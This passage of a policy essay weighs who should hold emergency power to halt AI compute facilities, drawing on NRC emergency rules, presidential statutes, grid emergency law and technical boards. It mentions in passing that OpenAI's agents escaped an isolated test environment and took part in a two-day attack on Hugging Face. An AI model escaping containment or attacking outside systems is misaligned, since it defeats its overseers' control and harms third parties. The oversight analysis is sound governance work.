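The clause also applies in the same way to every emergency, whether the chairman has ten minutes or two days to act. According to the fact sheet, he may ask other commissioners for advice but does not have to. As the earlier example showed, letting the chairman decide alone is worth the loss of accuracy only when the harm is growing quickly. An AI statute could require the chair to poll the other members when there is time, or to record why he or she did not.

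### The dispute over Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC had not licensed the plant and could not give orders to its operator. But many Americans lived in Japan, and some American plants had similar reactors. The NRC's operations center monitored the accident around the clock until May 16. On March 16 the agency advised Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave, although the evacuation planning zone around US plants extends only about 10 miles.

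Gregory Jaczko, the chairman, led the response. His critics alleged that he had assumed emergency powers over a foreign plant that the NRC did not regulate, had not kept the other commissioners fully informed, and had never given them the report that section 3 requires. The other four commissioners, two from each party, also wrote to the White House about his leadership more broadly, accusing him of bullying career staff and undermining the commission.

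In December 2011 the House committee's majority staff argued that Jaczko was behaving like the single administrator that Congress had rejected in 1980. They blamed his reading of the reorganization plan and noted that a similar reading by Shirley Jackson, chairman in the late 1990s, had also caused friction. In 1999 the NRC's inspector general had warned that members' differing interpretations of the plan could damage their relations. The staff's report was partisan and mostly concerned other quarrels, especially over a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. But two of the four commissioners who complained belonged to Jaczko's own party, so the dispute is hard to dismiss as entirely political.

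Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman for whom Jaczko had once worked, published a defense of him four days before the Republican report. Markey's office (2011) argued that Jaczko had kept his colleagues fully informed, and cited NRC guidance that gives the chairman "sole discretion" over when to declare an emergency. It also pointed to an earlier case in which a chairman had evidently used the emergency powers to direct the agency's early response and a policy review.

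The inspector general largely cleared Jaczko on this issue in June 2012. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2012) summarizes the reasoning. Section 2 of the plan makes the chairman the agency's principal executive and spokesman, which gave Jaczko enough authority for what he did. He had made no policy decisions on his own that affected American plants, so he had not needed the special powers in section 3. He had also made reasonable efforts to inform the other members through briefings and written updates.

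But the inspector general could not establish from Jaczko whether he had believed he was using section 3. Jaczko had given no clear answer to investigators, a fellow commissioner or members of Congress. He had never declared a section 3 emergency, and neither the plan nor any procedure that the investigators found required him to. Press accounts added to the confusion. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the inspector general had upheld Jaczko's "declaration" of an emergency, though according to the inspector general he had made none under section 3. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* described his use of the emergency powers as consistent with precedent, although they were meant for American plants. More than a year after the accident, informed people still disagreed about whether anyone had used the power.

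The inspector general's legal conclusion is persuasive, because advising Americans abroad and directing the NRC's own staff did not require a vote. But it also means a chairman can avoid the duties attached to the emergency power. He can lead most of a response as the agency's chief executive and owe his colleagues no final report unless he claims to be acting under section 3. The inspector general noted that the other members are less able to hold him to those duties without a declaration. A drafter can prevent this by making the duties depend on what the holder does. For instance, any order to halt computing could trigger them, whatever legal basis the holder cites.

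The investigation criticized Jaczko's conduct outside the emergency more strongly. It found more than 15 instances in which his behavior discouraged open discussion, and five areas in which senior officials contradicted his testimony to Congress. When a task force proposed safety changes for American plants after Fukushima, Jaczko told staff to remove their own views from the paper presenting the proposals to the commission. The commissioners eventually got the information by other means, which the NRC's general counsel considered sufficient, but the commissioners found the paper's final cover memorandum worthless.

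If the chair supervises the staff who write the review papers, a group reviewing the chair's emergency order afterwards may see only the evidence that supports it. Intimidation can also leave the chair poorly informed. The inspector general reported that some senior officials had begun to avoid Jaczko and might have limited what they told him, although everyone interviewed said they would still bring him a safety problem. The 1980 rule that any employee may go directly to the commissioners is worth copying, but it helps only if employees feel safe using it.

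Jaczko had announced his resignation before the inspector general's report appeared. Lawmakers reacted to the report mostly along party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Long-Awaited NRC IG Report Gets Mixed Reception on Capitol Hill* (2014). Two House subcommittees examined the agency's governance on July 24, 2012, and received the report among the papers submitted (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *NRC Policy and Governance Oversight*, 2012).

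Representative Lee Terry, a Nebraska Republican, tried in two successive Congresses to rewrite the rules by statute. One of his complaints was that the law did not define an emergency. His bill, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reorganization Plan Codification and Complements Act, never became law, and Section 3 still has the wording that caused the dispute.

### Notice to Congress

Congress did adopt a narrower measure. A spending law of December 2014 contains a permanent reporting rule, which the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* (2016) sets out as section 5854 of title 42. It has four requirements:

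- Within one day of starting to use section 3, the chairman must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees, and explain the circumstances.
- While the powers are in use, the chairman must report to the committees at least once a week.
- Within one day of giving up the powers, the chairman must notify the committees.
- The committees must receive the final report within one day after the commission does.

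If this rule had applied to the 66 days of monitoring in 2011, and if Jaczko had been acting under section 3, he would have had to send Congress about nine weekly reports, and his colleagues would have known by March 12 which powers he was using. But the rule would not have settled the actual dispute, because it applies only to action under section 3, and a chairman who relies on section 2 still does not have to notify anyone.

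The 2014 rule also repeats an omission from 1980 by covering a commissioner who exercises delegated emergency powers but not a staff member who does so. It gives neither the other commissioners nor Congress a new way to stop the chairman. It is useful because it makes him explain his actions while the events are still fresh. The weekly reports also make it awkward for him to prolong an emergency without good reason, because he needs something to report each week.

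PolicyRisk's *Notification and Reports by Chairman* shows that the rule was still in the federal code in April 2026. The rule does not require the chairman or the committees to publish the notices, so a later use of the powers could have attracted little public attention. An AI statute should require publication, with secret technical details removed, because customers who lose service will want to know who ordered the halt and why.

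The NRC has changed more than section 3 has. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reorganize and to decide reactor applications within 18 months. An executive order cannot amend the 1980 plan, but Trump's dismissal of Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, in June 2025 affects how the plan works. In 1980 the commission's majority worried that the president would control the chairman. The other four members were supposed to be safer from dismissal, which made them a credible check on the chairman. If the president can dismiss them too, they may hesitate to challenge an emergency order that he supports, or to defend a chairman who refuses to give one.

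### What would carry over to a compute facility

Section 3 would settle the voting question Sunstein left open in his outline for an AI commission. The members could keep control of rules, licenses and policy, while the chair alone ordered emergency halts under guidelines the members had approved. The rest of the nuclear model depends on conditions that do not yet exist for AI.

The NRC knows in advance whom to call in an emergency. Every commercial reactor has a fixed address, a licensed operator and an emergency plan. The commission also stations inspectors permanently at the plants, under a program that Congress, in a 1983 law reproduced by CustomsMobile, told it to accelerate. The federal government does not license compute facilities. An AI statute that copied section 3 without creating a license or register would give the chair power over "licensed" facilities when there were none.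 At a minimum, operators above a set amount of computing power would have to register each site and name someone who can shut it down at any hour.

Resident inspectors would be useful at the largest data centers, but less useful than at a reactor. An inspector could confirm that the machines were off and give the chair evidence that does not depend on the company's logs. But an inspector cannot see what a model is doing by walking past the racks. To learn that, the inspector would need independent access to records of network traffic and computing jobs, which could expose the private data of every customer in the building.

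Reactor accidents can also move quickly, so the usual contrast between slow reactors and fast software is only partly right. Three Mile Island's core was badly damaged within hours, before the commissioners could have held a useful meeting. The plant's design gave officials time. The reactor automatically stopped its chain reaction in seconds, so nobody needed to order a shutdown by the time Hendrie and his colleagues were arguing about evacuation. A thick concrete containment building held back most of the radioactive material.

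Section 3 was therefore a response to poor coordination and unclear advice after an automatic shutdown. The AI bills of 2026 would have an official make an earlier decision, whether to shut the system down at all. Nuclear experience supports this less than it first appears to. It does support building the first stop into the facility, with an official to decide what happens next and step in if the automatic stop fails. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule is a rough private equivalent. AI systems have nothing as reliable as a containment building. The isolated test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July was meant to serve as one.

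The largest difference from the nuclear case is that an AI model can be copied. Its weights can be in several data centers at once, so shutting down one may leave the same model running in another. The phrase "facility or materials" in section 3 suggests a partial answer, since the NRC also has authority over nuclear material outside power plants, for example in a hospital. An AI statute could cover either a particular facility or a particular model, so that one order applied to every licensed site running the model. The order would still not stop a stolen copy on unregistered machines. Control over materials is far more effective in the nuclear case because uranium is hard to obtain and impossible to duplicate.

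In 2011 the NRC's chairman was right to act on the Fukushima disaster even though his agency did not regulate the plant, but his colleagues had good reason to ask which powers he was using. Anyone drafting an AI statute should also expect a dangerous system outside the agency's jurisdiction, which might be running in another country or on rented machines too small to need a license. The chair could not order a halt there, but could still warn potential victims, share technical evidence and ask domestic companies to block the system's traffic. The statute should grant this coordinating role separately from the power to stop a facility, and should impose the same duty to notify the other members whenever the chair uses either one.

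## Giving the power to the president

The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can give orders only to companies that the commission regulates. The president directs every executive department, so giving the president the power to stop a facility would prevent most disputes about which agency is in charge. But the president has no general authority to halt a private business. Each order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, and the statutes that come closest to authorizing a shutdown were written for telephone networks, foreign threats and military supplies.

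### What three existing laws allow

| Law | Required finding | What the president may order | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 (wire) | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Closing a wire communication facility, or government use of it | Up to six months after the war or threat ends, or less if Congress so resolves |
| Communications Act, section 706 (radio) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Closing a radio station, or government use of it | No fixed limit |
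| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad | Blocking dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | One year, renewable without limit |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | A judgment that the step is needed for national defense | Giving defense orders priority and allocating materials, services and facilities | No fixed limit per order, but Congress must keep renewing the act |

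Section 706 comes closest to an off switch. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress added this power over wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A congressional report on the bill noted that a similar power from the First World War was no longer in force. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) objects that a president can use section 706 in wartime or a national emergency without asking Congress, though a national emergency that involves no war or threat of war is enough only for radio.

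Probably only part of a data center counts as a wire facility. The Communications Act's definition covers equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals by cable. That should include the fiber lines and routers that link the building to the internet, but perhaps not the chips that train a model. Closing the connections would cut off the model's users and stop an agent inside from attacking anyone outside, but a training run could continue. The penalties, which date from 1951, are also small. A company that willfully defies an order faces a fine of up to $5,000, although general sentencing law may allow more. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day.

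IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, is the basis for most American economic sanctions. A president can declare the emergency and issue the order on the same day. In January 2021, Trump used the act to order rules that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The act would cover a foreign firm that rented chips in Virginia for an attack. It probably would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July, because the danger came from an American company's own test. A president could cite the company's foreign investors to meet the requirement of a foreign interest in the property, but that would not make the threat foreign.

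Court rulings have made a broad reading of IEEPA riskier. The act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The seller of a chatbot could claim the same exemption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, despite its broad language about regulating imports. When the act does apply, though, an emergency can last for decades. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

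The Defense Production Act is mostly meant to get things made, not to stop work. Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct companies to produce ventilators. The act also lets the president allocate facilities, and a president might use that power to give a data center's computing to the military. This would displace the company's own work, but the machines would stay on and the military would need a use for them. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that President Biden already stretched the act in 2023 when he used it to make AI developers report on training and testing. Biden could at least point to a clause on gathering information, but the act has no such clause to support an order to shut a facility down.

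The act may also have lapsed when a president needs it. Mehra notes that Congress let it lapse in 1990, so during the Gulf War President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to imitate some of its provisions. The version in force when Mehra wrote ran only until September 30, 2025. Anyone relying on the act in a draft would first need to check whether Congress has renewed it.

### Acting without a statute

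On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Two laws, including the Defense Production Act of the time, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to issue such an order must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that his command of the armed forces did not allow him to seize mills at home to keep up production.

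Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 and left it out of the labor law it passed that year.

A president who halted a domestic training run today would probably be in Jackson's uncertain middle category, because Congress has neither granted that power nor clearly refused it. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September. That bill would have required developers to build in a means of shutdown, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the president may order one. If Congress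 passed the AI Kill Switch Act with its conditions intact, a president who ignored them would be in a much weaker position than now. A narrow statute would therefore restrain the president as well as the secretary.

A government lawyer could try to distinguish the steel case, since a stop order leaves the owner in possession and may last only a few hours. The argument would be stronger if a system were attacking military networks, because presidents have some constitutional authority to repel sudden attacks. It would be weak for a model that might become dangerous next month. Black objected that Truman had made policy for private industry, which is Congress's job, and a president who closes a data center based on a forecast is doing much the same.

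The steel companies won, but the government held their mills for almost eight weeks. A district judge ruled against Truman on April 29, and the court of appeals suspended that ruling until the Supreme Court could decide. An unlawful halt of a compute facility could last just as long.

### The two-step power over the electricity grid

In 2015 Congress divided an emergency power between the president and a cabinet secretary. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1*, works in this order:

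1. The president gives the energy secretary a written determination that identifies a grid security emergency. This can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack, and imminent danger is enough.
2. The president promptly tells the relevant committees of Congress what the determination contains and why.
3. The secretary consults other agencies and the industry as far as time allows.
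4. The secretary orders the measures that he or she judges necessary, with or without notice or a hearing.
5. The order expires after 15 days at most. The secretary can reissue it for up to 15 more, as often as needed, but each time the president must confirm in writing that the emergency or the need for the measure continues.

The Energy Department's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, treat the emergency as declared only once the secretary has the president's document. This makes it clear when the powers begin, whereas in 2011 nobody could establish when the NRC chairman's powers had begun. The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) published its procedures as a final rule about 19 months after the law's deadline. Under these procedures, an internal council makes recommendations, but the secretary makes the final decision, according to Utility Dive.

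The split gives each official the decision they know more about. Judging whether the country is under attack takes intelligence and political judgment, while choosing which lines to disconnect is a technical matter that a president has no reason to decide. The consultation clause is also better than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act because it makes an exception for urgent cases. Companies that incur substantial costs in obeying an order can ask regulators for a way to recover them, so they have less reason to resist.

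Section 215A might already apply to a compute facility in one narrow case. An order can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a very large data center is arguably a user. If someone were attacking the grid from inside the data center, the secretary could perhaps order the facility to disconnect. But the order must protect the grid, so an attack only on banks would not qualify. A cyberattack must also be a "malicious act", which does not clearly describe the actions of an AI agent that nobody told to attack anything.

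An earlier bill, *HR 5026*, which the U.S. House passed in June 2010, would have sent the president's determination to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission instead of the secretary of energy. The 2015 choice of the secretary looks better in hindsight, because the commission had no quorum for about six months in 2017. No president had publicly declared a grid security emergency by the end of 2025, so nobody knows how long the first two steps would take at night with incomplete evidence.

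### The "internet kill switch" dispute of 2010

The day after the House passed its grid bill, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill with a similar structure that proved far more controversial. It would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency". The director of a new center in the Department of Homeland Security could then order emergency measures at designated critical infrastructure, such as power plants and telephone networks. The director would have to choose the least disruptive means that would work. Each measure would last 30 days, and the government could extend it for 30 days at a time.

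The press called this an "internet kill switch". The label better fitted an earlier bill, proposed in 2009 by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe, which referred to the "limitation or shutdown" of internet traffic to critical networks. But Lieberman reinforced the label when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

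Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the bill was too unclear about which systems it covered and what the government could do to them. They feared that an emergency measure could cut off lawful speech. Technology companies worried that officials who did not understand their networks could cause unintended damage. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president broader powers with fewer conditions, so their bill would make a drastic order less likely. They were largely right about the text, but section 706 lets a president close cable facilities only during a war or threat of war, and a cyber emergency would have been easier to declare.

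The sponsors twice limited the proposed power. In late June 2010 their committee approved a version requiring Congress's consent for any emergency longer than 120 days. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests, which made the American proposal look worse. The senators reintroduced the bill in February as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. It now included a clause denying any federal official the authority to shut down the internet, and it let owners contest their designation in court. Neither version became law. A broader cybersecurity bill that Lieberman and Collins sponsored in 2012 omitted the emergency power and also failed.

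The opponents therefore defeated a limited power and left an older, vaguer one in force. Today's critics of AI kill switches risk the same result, with export controls as the power left in force. A drafter can partly answer the 2010 objection by defining the target narrowly, because halting one data center leaves people other ways to communicate, while an order to a national telephone network might not. A drafter could also easily include, from the start, a clause stating what officials may never shut down. The senators added such a clause in 2011, when few of their critics were still listening.

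### What Trump has said about stopping AI

The press has often overstated Trump's brief remarks in 2026. In a Fox Business interview that aired on April 15, he answered "there should be" when asked whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI controls, took this as support. Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026) went further and described a government-mandated switch, though it acknowledged that Trump had given no details about who would control it. Trump agreed that there should be safeguards or a switch, but he did not propose one or claim the power for himself.

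By September Trump was treating the problem as solved. Axios reported on September 10 that he had said of dangerous machines, "we always have something to stop them". Three days later he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also claimed in the post, without naming a law, that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". According to the Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

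On September 29, President Trump chose voluntary measures. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he signed the companies' agreement that day. A same-day executive order tells agencies to use the term "super intelligence" but changes no statute and puts no duty on private firms, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies have since promised to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said the companies also want the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on December 4.

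In a *60 Minutes* interview aired on November 8, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not put the country behind China, and that he was "absolutely" open to working with Democrats on AI safety. But Giella recalls that before the midterms Trump had promised to be "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress, so it is unclear whether he would sign a kill switch bill. Trump also said he had warned the head of a large AI company to get ready for jail, and that the person then "totally changed everything".

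Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns* presents the threat as Trump's personal intervention. IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* attributes it to his team and stresses that Trump gave no name, date, allegation or evidence. If the story is true, the administration stopped a company's activity without an order that a court, Congress or the public could examine. Even if it is exaggerated, it suggests Trump sees the threat of prosecution as a substitute for a formal power to order a stop. In his reported remarks, Trump does not say who should hold such a power or under what conditions.

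### Is the president the right holder?

The president's best qualification is control of information. A commerce secretary may not know that the suspect model also runs in a classified military system, or that an intelligence agency has seen the same attack abroad. The president can order all of these agencies to share what they know, and no department can refuse to carry out the president's decision. Giella reports, for instance, that after a series of technology outages in November, the director of national intelligence said within days that investigators had found no cyberattack.

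The president is also easier to reach than most officials. A military aide is always nearby with the equipment the president would use to order a nuclear strike, so the government already knows how to get a decision from the president within minutes. But the nuclear system depends on trained crews who watch for missile launches and know whom to call, and AI has no equivalent. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. A president will usually hear about an alarm only after several advisers have decided it deserves the president's time, and each of them can be wrong.

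The president is elected and so has a better claim than a secretary to make a choice that could cost billions of dollars or lead to many deaths. But voters judge a president on many subjects at once, and they cannot vote again on a president in a second term, though they can punish the president's party. An advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that 81 percent of voters in its own poll before the November election wanted candidates who support AI safety. Even if that figure is right, a president could not learn from it whether to stop a particular facility.

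Political interest is a more serious problem, because it could make a president reluctant to stop one company's facility and eager to stop another's. Trump announced the Stargate data center venture with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, and seven technology companies signed a White House pledge on electricity in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Halting one of those companies' sites would mean admitting that a project he had promoted was dangerous. By contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, according to Financial Express. Any order he gave against Anthropic would look like punishment, even if good evidence supported it.

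The government's own use of AI gives the president a second interest. A presidential memo in June barred companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The rule prevents soldiers from losing a tool in mid-operation because a supplier objects. But if a model misbehaved everywhere at once, the president, as commander in chief, would have to choose between stopping it and keeping it for the armed forces. The stop power therefore needs an explicit rule for military systems, whoever holds it.

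Courts have less power to review a president's decision than an agency's. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A company could still argue that the president had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it would have more trouble arguing that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence. If a secretary signs the order, the company can make that argument too. This is a good reason to have a secretary sign the order, even when the president has made the decision.

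### Ordering, vetoing and extending

A statute can give the president a role in the shutdown decision without giving the president the emergency power itself. The effect of that role depends on whether the president acts before or after the machines stop.

Suppose the law requires both the president and a secretary to approve a stop, as section 215A does in effect. If each judges independently and is right 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier cost example, both will approve 64 percent of warranted stops and 4 percent of unwarranted ones. The expected loss per alarm rises from $298 million to $384 million even if the president's approval takes no extra time, because missed stops cost much more than unwarranted ones in that example. If the president follows the secretary's advice, accuracy does not change and every hour spent getting the signature costs $4 million. Requiring the president's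 approval before a stop makes sense only if an unwarranted stop would do far more harm than the example assumes, which may be true of the electricity grid.

A presidential veto lets the secretary stop the facility at once and the president lift the order later. A president as fallible as the secretary would still end some warranted stops, but the machines would be off during the review, and investigators would have time to gather better evidence. The securities laws already give the president a similar power to disapprove certain trading halts. The danger is that a favored company will go straight to the White House. A drafter can make that more awkward by requiring any presidential decision to lift an order to be in writing, with published reasons.

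A stop subject only to a veto continues if the president does nothing, but a stop that needs an extension ends. Requiring an extension suits long shutdowns because somebody with a national mandate has to defend each renewal. If section 215A's 15-day limit had applied to the June order against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, Trump would have had to renew it once in writing. He might well have done so, but Congress would then have known that the decision was his.

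The AI Kill Switch Act gives the president none of these formal roles. A president could still press the secretary, under threat of dismissal, to issue or withhold a stop order, without anyone having to record the request. A duty to disclose any White House instruction about a stop order would reveal some of that influence without adding an approval that could delay the order.

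## Giving the power to a standing technical board

A secretary or a president who receives an alarm about an AI system will need specialists to explain it. A standing technical board would give those specialists a formal role. Congress could let the board order a halt itself, or limit it to recommending one to an official who decides. These two versions need different staff, data and rules.

| Need | Board that recommends | Board that orders |
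|---|---|---|
| Duty staff | Someone on call who can reach the members | Qualified staff at their desks day and night, with authority to act before the members meet |
| Data | Access to company records and staff on request | Live data from facilities on computing jobs, network traffic and power use |
| Security clearance | Members who can read classified evidence | Members and the duty staff on every shift |
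| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure may be enough, because an official makes the decision | No shares in AI companies and no recent pay from them, because nobody else checks the order first |

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for leave and training. Having two people on each shift would take ten to twelve. Board members with other work cannot cover these shifts. In practice, then, a board can stop a facility within minutes only if a duty officer acts for it, following rules that the members wrote.

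A standing board would find it harder to get data than staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI developers, argues that public disclosures are not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up against deception. A board that only recommends shutdowns could do useful work at the lower levels, but one that orders them would need something close to the highest, because its duty officer would need current information about what a model is doing, not an audit from last quarter.

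### A board that can only recommend

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, oversees the sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The president appoints its five civilian members with the Senate's consent (DNFSB, 2021). Its mission is to give the energy secretary "independent analysis, advice, and recommendations" (DNFSB, *Enabling Legislation*, 2016). The secretary both operates and regulates these sites, so without the board the department would largely be checking itself.

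The secretary may reject a recommendation but may not ignore it. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version, and the secretary may comment.
2. The board sends the final recommendation and publishes it.
3. The secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or in part, within 45 days of publication. The board may allow up to 45 days more.
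4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board reaffirms or revises its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. The secretary has 90 days to plan how to carry out whatever he or she has accepted, and a year to finish the work or explain the delay to Congress.

If the secretary used all the standard time, an accepted recommendation would take almost a year and a half to go from draft to finished work. That may suit the repair of an old ventilation system, but it is too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted two days.

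The board can use a faster route when there is an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. It sends its recommendation to the energy secretary and the president at the same time, with a copy to the defense secretary. The energy secretary gives the president an opinion on it, and the president decides. The board must promptly publish the recommendation, and the president must promptly tell Congress the decision and the reasons for it.

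This route removes the long comment periods and takes the final decision away from the secretary, who might be reluctant to close the department's own plant. But it sets no deadline for the president. If the president does nothing, even an urgent recommendation has no legal effect. The secretary could stop work at the site in the meantime because the department runs it. No federal official runs a private data center, so a similar AI board would need to advise someone who already has the power to order a shutdown. The statute should also require that person to decide within hours.

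The board's influence comes mainly from publicity, since a secretary who rejects a safety warning has to defend that choice in public. In an AI emergency, immediate publication could backfire, because an AI agent with internet access might read the recommendation before anyone acted on it. The nuclear law exempts classified information, and an AI law could delay publication until the machines are off.

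The board also depends on the department for information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to its sites. Congress responded in 2019 by changing the board's right of "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the secretary had assigned to a facility. An AI company would have at least as much reason as the department to interpret an access right narrowly, so a drafter should list the records and systems the right covers.

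### Experts whom the prime minister may not overrule

After Fukushima, Japan protected its specialists' decisions from the head of government. Under the earlier rules, the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency, set up the task force and decided on evacuations, according to The Japan Times' *Nuclear accident law takes effect* (2000). A commission of experts only gave technical advice. When the tsunami hit in March 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan headed the emergency headquarters himself, according to Chijiwa's (2026) review of crisis management in the prime minister's office.

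One episode shows why Kan's involvement became controversial. On the evening of March 12, he asked whether pumping seawater into a damaged reactor could restart the nuclear chain reaction. He had not ordered anyone to stop, but an executive of the plant's owner, who was at the prime minister's office, telephoned the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop pumping until Kan approved. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept the water flowing, which was probably the right decision. A head of government's question can have the effect of an order even when he only wants information.

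In 2012 the Japanese parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its chair and four other members to five-year terms, with the consent of both houses. The same reform amended the nuclear disaster law. The prime minister still heads the emergency headquarters and can direct ministries, local governments and plant operators, but may not give directions on matters that the Authority must judge solely on technical and specialist knowledge to keep a nuclear facility safe. The contents list of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Special Measures Concerning Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (1999), also includes a chapter on the Authority's guide to emergency preparedness, so the specialists set much of the response in advance.

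Under this division, the Authority would decide whether to pump seawater and the prime minister whether to evacuate a town. Other decisions, such as when to vent a reactor, are harder to assign. Venting can keep the reactor from bursting, but it releases radioactive gas over the people living nearby, so the right time depends partly on how far the evacuation has got. Japan has had no comparable accident since 2012, so the limit remains largely untested.

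The Authority can also order reactors to stop, and has been willing to use that power at great cost to their owners. In April 2019 it refused to give power companies more time to build required defenses against terrorism. Kyushu Electric missed the deadline and shut down its Sendai 1 reactor in March 2020. This is good evidence that an expert body can resist industry pressure, but the Authority had months to decide, which a board would not have in an emergency.

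An AI statute could copy the Japanese limit by letting only the board decide whether a system is still under its operator's control. A secretary would then decide whether to stop the system, taking into account the hospitals and banks that rely on the same facility. A president could dismiss the secretary over that decision but could not order the board to change its finding.

### Grid operators, who give orders within minutes

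In the United States, technical staff give emergency orders most routinely on the power grid. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. If demand is too high or a major line fails, lines and plants can overload and disconnect one after another. Operators can prevent this by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

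Each region of the North American grid has a reliability coordinator, a control center that monitors many utilities at once. Its certified staff work in shifts and can order a utility to cut power to some customers. The utility must comply unless it physically can't or the order would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. It cannot ask for a hearing first. For the most dangerous overloads, the rules require operators to bring the grid back within its limits in 30 minutes or less.

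The blackout of August 14, 2003, showed what happens when the people with this authority do not use it. At about 3:05 p.m., the first of three important high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into a tree. Operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, were not receiving alarms because their control room software had failed. At 4:06 the failures began to spread out of control, and within seven minutes they reached much of the northeastern United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

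A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that FirstEnergy had not understood the deteriorating condition of its system. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, said that cutting 1,500 megawatts of service in northern Ohio would have kept the blackout "a local Ohio problem". The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* also reports that the inquiry's first recommendation was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. Congress did so in 2005.

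Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had the expertise and the authority to act without a vote, but they didn't have a correct picture of the grid. The regional coordinator, which should have caught their mistake, was also working with incomplete and outdated data. A technical board overseeing AI facilities would probably make the same mistake without live data, even if its members were excellent.

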